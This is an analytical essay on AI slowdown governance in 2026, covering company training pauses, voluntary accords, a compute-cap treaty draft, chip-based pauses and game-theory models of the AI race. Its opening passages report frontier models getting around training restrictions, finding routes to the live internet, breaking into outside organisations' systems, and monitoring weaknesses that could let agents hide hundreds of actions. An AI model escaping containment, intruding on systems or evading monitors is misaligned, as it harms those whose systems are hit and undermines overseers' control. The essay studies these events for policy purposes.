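The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, although it had said it would not resume training the model that got around the restrictions. It told the public on 23 October, three weeks later. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out. They found several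 routes to the live internet, which OpenAI says it closed.

Anthropic's pauses drew less attention. At the end of July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

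These cases counter the objection that a frontier developer can't realistically stop. OpenAI stopped most work on its best models within days, though no law required it to. But in September the affected run failed to shut down automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause a suspicious activity if they could not rule out a real violation within 30 minutes.

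OpenAI also decided which work to stop, set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

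The pauses were also cheap in terms of progress. Anthropic cites METR's finding that the length of task a frontier model can complete half the time doubles about every four months, or 122 days. If a developer made no progress at all during a pause, its models would fall behind that trend by a factor of:

2^(11/122) ≈ 1.06 for 11 days

2^(183/122) ≈ 2.8 for six months

A developer can probably catch up after losing 6%. No frontier developer has yet accepted a loss anywhere near what a half-year delay would cause, so the pauses of 2026 are poor evidence of what one would do if making a model safe took that long. The pauses also had little to do with the size of training runs. OpenAI paused because it could not contain its agents, and it resumed when it thought it could contain them.

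### Calls to slow down together

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, warning that AI systems might be able to design and train their successors within two years. It called for leading laboratories to slow down or pause together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) stresses that a pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time, each with a way to check that the others had stopped. In practice this requires both American and Chinese participation.

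The Fudan analysts in Shanghai also point to the timing. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing three days earlier, and it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days later. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, accused the company of seeking government intervention to protect its position. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called Anthropic's approach to policy "fear-based marketing".

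A developer can propose a joint pause and keep releasing new models without contradicting itself, just as a driver can support a lower speed limit and keep up with traffic until it takes effect. Its motives are harder to judge, because a developer that offers to pause only if everyone else does gives up nothing until they accept, and its warnings about powerful AI could also impress investors. The Fudan analysts argue that Anthropic expressed only a vague willingness to join a pause itself.

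Employees joined in the next month, when more than 1,000 people working at frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request is modest, since they did not ask their employers to slow down yet. But a slowdown would interrupt work that many of them do and depend on for their income, so financial self-interest is a less likely motive for them than for the companies.

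Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also embed outside evaluators, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

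Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He apparently thinks each company can judge for itself when to wait. That approach works if the dangers come mainly from a company's own releases, but it does not address the worry behind Anthropic's rewritten policy, which is that a company may believe it should wait and still carry on for fear of being overtaken.

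None of the replies included a date, a pace or a limit on compute. Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed on the principle, but the only practical commitment was to give evaluators access.

### One accord with two names

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed a two-page agreement, including a page of signatures. The press has used two names for it. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and that Trump posted it online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

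The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Google, Meta and xAI therefore accepted at home the kind of voluntary oversight that they did not endorse in the Paris Call six weeks later. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign the accord.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the terms at length. Each company commits to four layers of control:

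- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- an internal team to check that these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing
- an independent committee of the board to receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems

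The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It is a weak political commitment because none of its four layers limits training, requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or penalizes a company for ignoring them. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press, but an overseer would need powers that the document does not provide.

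Commentators have mostly described the accord as a continuation of existing policy. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026) finds in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord is a positive step in many ways but leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation.

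The main commitments from 2026 depend on quite different things:

| Commitment | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | Nothing, though its board can change the policy |
| Anthropic delays a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument | Anthropic believing that it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic delays such a model to match others' safety | Strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk |
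| Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators | Nothing for Anthropic; OpenAI made its promise in reply |
| Anthropic supports a joint slowdown | Rivals in several countries, governments and verification |
| Six companies set up four layers of control | Nothing, but no legal duty |

The unconditional promises concern reports, audits and controls. Every promise to slow down for longer than a company thinks fit depends on somebody else.

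### Whether promises can replace law

The United States has tried this approach before. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that some commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Three years later, Congress has still passed no such regulations. The 2026 accord is clearer about what an auditor should examine, but each company still chooses its own auditor.

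Anthropic's policy has the same weakness. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this review does not judge the results. Reviewers of its risk reports examine the substance more closely. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of these reviewers. This is a real improvement, but none of the reviewers can order the company to stop training.

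A company that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks its reputation, though American law can occasionally add a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might face a case. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's mid-2026 valuation. But a developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

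Competition weakens promises when they become expensive to keep. Anthropic attributed its change of policy to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said in June that safety frameworks should "continue to be developed through democratic institutions", according to Fortune (2026). The president, who could propose such rules, wants the companies to police themselves. Each of the three leaves part of the job of restraining development to another. Promises cannot simply fill the gap until a law passes, because some of them depend on the law.

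A stock listing makes restraint even harder. In mid-November Anthropic was preparing to list at a valuation of between $1.3 trillion and $1.45 trillion, according to an editorial in The National. Investors who pay that much expect rapid growth, and a long pause would lower the share price and, with it, the value of employees' shares. Listing also imposes some discipline, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about risks, such as the one Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that powerful systems might escape human control. But securities law protects people who buy the shares, and it allows a company to train a dangerous model if it has honestly told investors that it intends to.

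The case for voluntary standards is stronger than these weaknesses suggest. Companies can adopt them in weeks and revise them as they learn, whereas the first caps under the climate convention took five years. OpenAI's September pause ended before a legislature could have scheduled a hearing. No law required the pilot review in which METR and Redwood found weaknesses. Voluntary standards also spread to other companies, and legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, which became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

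However, no company had a practice of long pauses for them to copy, and long pauses are the measure a company is least likely to adopt alone. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the US government could require American companies to slow down with little preparation by the government. One of its proposals would require a developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, with auditors inside the company to check. This would leave 5% for making models more capable. The group argues that this would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could distill or steal would be less capable.

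Even 5% of the computing power at the largest companies is a lot. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, it would have been about 87,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours, or 10^26 in just under five weeks. Such a rule would slow research considerably, because experiments would compete with training for the same chips, but it would not cap the size of any single run.

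## What a binding limit on training would contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the most detailed treaty text that would cap the size of a training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI's leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, so the proposed limits are meant to stop everyone from building it, for decades if necessary. A government that saw less danger could keep the treaty's structure and set higher limits.

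### The MIRI draft

The draft sets three limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train a model further if it dates from before the agreement.
- Anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP, up to those ceilings, needs approval first.

Smaller runs need no permission. For a run that needs approval, the developer submits its code, training data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts, so either country could block a run in the other, including one at Stanford or Tsinghua. The inspectors also check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. A technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

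Inspectors could not enforce the cap on chips they did not know about. Members would therefore have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites under international monitoring. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than hobbyists spend. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, working efficiently, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

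The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could admit other members and would decide by consensus. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement. They would need authorisation to sell those states any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology. Chipmakers introduced that technology around 2011 and still use it for cars and household electronics, so a government that stayed out would put much more than its AI industry at risk. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then escalate to other means of disrupting the work. If those means included military force, the UN Charter would be an obstacle, since it allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

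The text contains the duty, checks and consequences that a binding limit needs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### How far the cap lies below present practice

Scher and colleagues describe the cap as slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, and give China's DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek trains unusually economically, however. The largest American runs are much further above the cap, judging by Epoch AI's estimates:

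| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest models, but the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, so the multiple in late 2026 is probably well above 500.

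Under the cap, companies could keep running existing models on monitored chips, and customers could keep using them. But developers could no longer make better models in the usual way, through larger training runs. They could train a new model with at most about three times the compute used for GPT-3, though they could use much better methods than OpenAI had in 2020.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

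Better methods are also the cap's main weakness, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that needs C₀ today will need this much after t years:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ r^t

For a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today, the rate of improvement makes a large difference:

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Years until it needs less than 10^22 FLOP | Years until a run at the cap matches Grok 4 |
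|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Once a capability needs less than 10^22 FLOP, a developer can reproduce it without telling anyone.

The MIRI draft's threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, based on that study and two later analyses. The sixfold and sixteenfold rates in the table are just points within that range. It is therefore uncertain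 whether the monitoring line would remain effective for one year or for four.

The table also assumes that progress is steady and helps runs of every size. Some gains appear mainly in very large runs, which would slow the erosion of a low cap. A single discovery could speed that erosion up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

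Members could lower the cap as methods improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can do so at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the United States and China disagreed, the old cap would return while the compute needed for training kept falling. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall as well. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, after two years inspectors would have to look for clusters of two H100s rather than sixteen, and eventually for ordinary home computers.

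Scher and colleagues would rather slow the improvement itself, so their draft restricts research on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, on spreading a training run over many small sites, and on better AI chips. Members would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, thinks governments would need some such restrictions to hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

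The ban on machine-learning papers may be the hardest part of the draft for the United States to accept. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment it is created. In 1979 the government sued under that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a ban violates free speech. A ban on machine-learning papers would affect far more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that some 70,000 people attend the main conferences.

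### Making chips that cannot train

Governments could also limit hardware rather than the size of training runs. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a "hardwired pause". Three of them, the Berkeley professors Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised it in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article that Mint ran in English. They want factories to stop making chips that can train frontier models and to make inference-only chips instead.

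Running a finished model, called inference, needs only the forward pass, while training also needs the backward pass. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday explains that inference-only chips would restrict operations required for training. In a stricter version, the manufacturer builds the parameters of one approved model into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want hardware tied to a model that a better one will soon replace. A pause would largely remove that drawback.

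Holliday speaks of a stop lasting "maybe 10 years". In their article, he and his co-authors say a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Better training methods would therefore still erode this limit, but governments would have more time because the stock of hardware that could use those methods would shrink.

At first, however, that stock would be very large. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, and nearly all of those chips can be used for training. The plan would phase them out only once factories produced enough inference-only chips. Until then, governments would need another limit, such as a cap on training runs. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. They would also allow "scientific preserves",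 where researchers could use training-capable chips openly under international control.

Reinforcement learning complicates the boundary between the two kinds of chip. Much of the work is having the model attempt tasks, which is inference. A developer could generate the attempts on inference-only chips and update the model on a much smaller number of old chips. Chips with one model built in would prevent this, because the model has to change as it learns.

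Scher and colleagues considered banning all new AI chips but thought the chips were too beneficial to give up as long as inspectors could track them. Their draft stops production only at factories that inspectors cannot monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) likewise reserves a complete halt for the worst case, and considers one feasible because only a handful of the necessary factories and suppliers exist.

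### Plan A and its moving ceiling

A third design allows frontier training to continue but controls its pace. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen, one of its authors, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

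According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two governments make their deal in 2029, pause in 2035, when models reach the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, and developers may train only in audited clusters. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes the years before the pause. Existing American and Chinese companies keep training new models under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise together, at the same rate. People everywhere can use the results. During the pause, the models work under tight security on making more capable ones safe.

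Plan A can tolerate far more hidden hardware than the MIRI draft can. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the remaining 1.5% of the chips it had at the end of 2025, it would have about 25,000 H100-equivalents in secret, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in little more than a day. MIRI's cap would fail under those conditions. Plan A could survive them for a while, since it aims to keep a secret project from overtaking the open ones, and the AI Futures Project calculates that overtaking them would take over a decade.

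According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the project's members also considered a complete and permanent pause, which they call Plan S, but they prefer a temporary one. Astral Codex Ten argues against waiting much longer than a decade or two because arms agreements tend to collapse (the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years), hidden chips become more dangerous with time, and cheaper training would eventually let small groups build dangerous models.

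A critique with the same main title, *AI 2040*, objects that the plan has "no actual decision procedures" and so contains only half a deal. This gap is serious because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the ceiling, and the plan's success depends on what happens when one of them thinks the next step is unsafe. In the MIRI draft, the existing limit stays in force if they disagree. That rule suits Plan A less well, because a government that was falling behind could use it to hold the other back. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also objects that computing power would keep growing during the pause and make a breakdown more dangerous.

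### Limits that depend on danger

Compute and chips matter only because they lead to dangerous abilities, so some designs would measure the abilities directly. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause related work. They all resume once agreed safety conditions are met.

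Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. The dangerous model, or an early version of it, would therefore already exist by the time anyone could test it. Barnett argues that this is too late. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a few, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

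Another option is to cap estimated risk, for example the chance that a model causes a catastrophe in a given month. The AI Futures Project considers this ideal if a government does it well, but more vulnerable than a compute rule to government incompetence or malice, because the estimates are subjective. Rival governments would be strongly tempted to judge each other's models too risky.

Waiting for evidence of danger can also backfire. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a laboratory that pauses while computing power keeps growing. The effect of the pause is:

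change in exposure to risk = exposure while waiting − exposure saved after resuming

The first term is the danger that the current model poses each month, multiplied by the length of the pause. The second is the exposure avoided because the laboratory resumes with more computing power and so spends less time at each dangerous level. In the paper's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of exposure and avoids 0.201. A pause adds more exposure as models become more dangerous, and one that begins after about 13 months raises the total risk. The result assumes that faster progress does not make each step disproportionately more dangerous. If that assumption holds, the result is an argument against triggers that take effect only once a model is already dangerous.

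*AI breakout time* borrows its measure from the Iran nuclear deal, which limited enrichment so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. A breakout is a secret or open advance beyond an agreed limit, meant to gain a decisive lead. An AI agreement could limit chips so that a country that decided to break the agreement would need at least a set amount of time to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would have to recalculate that time whenever training became more efficient.

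### Objections to a compute cap

Many critics consider compute a poor proxy for danger. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. For example, a large weather model may be harmless and a small model trained on virus genomes dangerous. The MIRI draft can exempt the weather model, but a cap on compute does little about the virus model, which would need separate rules on data and use. In the same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to scrutinize. Their argument supports the monitoring line at 10^22 FLOP better than the ban at 10^24. The ban is justified only if the danger is great enough to warrant prohibiting many harmless models to stop one harmful one.

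A cap on initial training would also miss much of today's progress, which comes from reinforcement learning and from letting a model reason for longer when it answers. MIRI's draft covers reinforcement learning because it defines a training run as any process that changes a model's parameters to improve it. Negotiators would still have to settle whether several small runs on the same model count as one. The draft does not cover longer reasoning, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Barnett replies that a dangerous amount of reasoning might need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. That is plausible for now, but it becomes less so as models need less compute to run.

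Another complaint is that a cap would freeze the present ranking. American developers could keep using models trained far above 10^24 FLOP, while Chinese rivals could no longer train models to the same level. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for limits below existing levels, shows the danger. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and Japan left the treaty in 1936. A compute cap would at least be the same for everyone, and Plan A would go further by giving all countries access to new models. But the leading companies would be better protected from new competitors than they are today. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that these companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them.

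Delay also has a downside, because better models might speed up medical research or make workers more productive. Investors seemed to expect financial losses too. On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). An analyst in the same article expected no material slowdown in AI companies' growth, since they could keep selling access to current models. He was probably right about the short term. Over a decade, the loss would depend on what the models that were never built could have done, which nobody can measure. Scher and colleagues accept the loss because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction far too high, but someone who put the chance at one in 100,000 could reasonably refuse.

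Finally, enforcement would give states new powers to watch people. The MIRI draft provides for interviews with researchers and checks on where they work. MIRI replies that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom, but this will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence soon. Plan A would intrude less at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the plan would restrict home computers only if production seemed likely to reach about twice current levels. Governments might then cap sales or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so they could not train AI.

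### What the United States, China and developers would give up

| Design | United States | China | Largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Its chance to extend its lead, and sole authority over larger runs | Its chance to catch up through training, and sole authority over larger runs | Larger models, and most research on training methods |
| Hardwired pause | Its chip designers' most valuable products | Its own training-capable chips, which it is spending heavily to develop | New frontier models for a decade or more |
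| Plan A | Its lead, in exchange for an enforced tie | Its chance to overtake, and secret programmes | Control over their own pace |
| Capability or risk trigger | The right to continue after a bad result | The same right | Any model that fails, until it is safe |

The same rules would apply to both countries, but the United States would give up an existing advantage, while China would mostly give up the hope of gaining one. Astral Codex Ten considers this a reason to expect Chinese agreement, since China is currently losing the race and would benefit from a tie. The same imbalance is also a reason to expect American reluctance.

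The United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors see work that is now secret. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading laboratories and read the companies' internal messages and work logs. OpenAI and Anthropic, which accuse Chinese companies of copying their models through fake accounts, would then have to open their offices to Chinese officials.

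## The argument that the side which restrains itself loses

Trump, some company leaders and many commentators defend the freedom to train with much the same argument, which runs as follows:

1. If we stop, our rival will carry on.
2. Whoever first builds a far more capable AI system gains a lasting advantage over everyone else.
3. The winner can keep that advantage and control the system.
4. Losing the race would be worse than the dangers of running it.
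5. We must therefore stay free to train.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a well-known version of this argument in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival will be at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats this passage as the essence of the view it opposes. It also quotes an essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that calls Chinese dominance of AI "the single greatest risk". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. In September 2026 Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

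This is an argument against unilateral restraint. Like Trump's fear of second place, it counts against a binding limit only if the rival would refuse the limit or cheat. Altman and Amodei have both said that democracies should build frontier AI before authoritarian states do, although both now also say the industry should pace its development.

### Prisoner's dilemma and assurance game

Supporters of racing often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, sets out this argument and disputes it.

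Suppose each government scores the possible results from 0 to 4 and ignores the risk of disaster. The American score comes first:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

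Now suppose that if either side races, there is a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves both with 0. Every score except the one for mutual restraint shrinks by 40%:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| US races | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.2, 1.2 |

The United States now prefers restraint if China restrains itself, because its payoff is 3 rather than 2.4, but it still prefers to race if China races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it can be sure the other will also show restraint.

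The change happens when racing alone becomes worth less than mutual restraint. With p as the chance of disaster:

4 × (1 − p) < 3, so p > 25%

If both governments consider the disaster much worse than defeat and score it at −6, the change already happens at 10%.

An assurance game can still end in a race. Let q be the chance, in American eyes, that China will restrain itself. With a 40% risk of disaster, restraint is the better choice for the United States if:

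3q + 0.6(1 − q) > 2.4q + 1.2(1 − q), so q > 50%

At a 30% risk, the United States would need to be about 78% confident that the other side would also hold back. Reliable evidence of compliance might be enough in an assurance game, but no amount of confidence is enough in a prisoner's dilemma, so a treaty would need penalties large enough to make racing unattractive.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind racing lead to what they call a "trust dilemma". If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, they reason, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over the systems, and damage to liberal democracy.

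### More racers and closer races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

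The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much teams dislike losing. A team's own safe victory is worth 1 to it, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e. If all the teams know one another's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as will not tempt the runner-up to overtake it by being more reckless. That level is:

safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the lead then shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%.

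Extra teams can make a disaster more likely because the best two tend to be closer together in capability. The average gap between them is a third of the full range of capability with two teams, and a tenth with nine. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams and enmity do most harm when taking risks matters more than skill. They also find, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capability. Teams that know the race is close can see how much caution could hurt their chances of winning.

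Each team in the model chooses only once, so none can respond to what a rival does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another limitation, which is that a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. For a team with enmity of 1, that is no worse than losing, so the model cannot represent a team that hates its rival but fears extinction more.

### When disaster is worse than defeat

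Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country scores 3 if both sides hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. They lower the score for both racing to 1 because a race is dangerous, and the score for racing alone to 3 because the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others. Racing alone is then no better than both sides holding back, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

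Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers only just support this. Racing and restraint both score 3 against a restrained rival, while racing scores 1 and restraint 0 against a racing rival. A government with these preferences would therefore never do worse by racing. Any further cut to the score for racing against a restrained rival would produce an assurance game. They mention a reason for such a cut, that extinction might be worse than a rival's victory, but leave it out of their tables. They stress that only the order of the scores matters.

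That reason is central to a model of two states by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Each state either races or pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which ruins both. If the winner paused, there is no such risk. A state will pause, provided that its rival does too, if:

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

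C is the cost of losing control, measured against the benefit of a safe victory, which counts as 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). The safety level of a state that races, s, is 0.85, and L is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ stands for technological uncertainty. (The e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.72.) The formula for pausing against a rival that races is similar. Together they give these thresholds for C:

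| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, with W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with a lead of 0.1, otherwise as in the first row | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Its rival | 2.8 | 13.4 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. When winner takes all, a safe defeat counts as 0, so a C of 1.6 means that the gap between catastrophe and defeat is 1.6 times the gap between defeat and victory.

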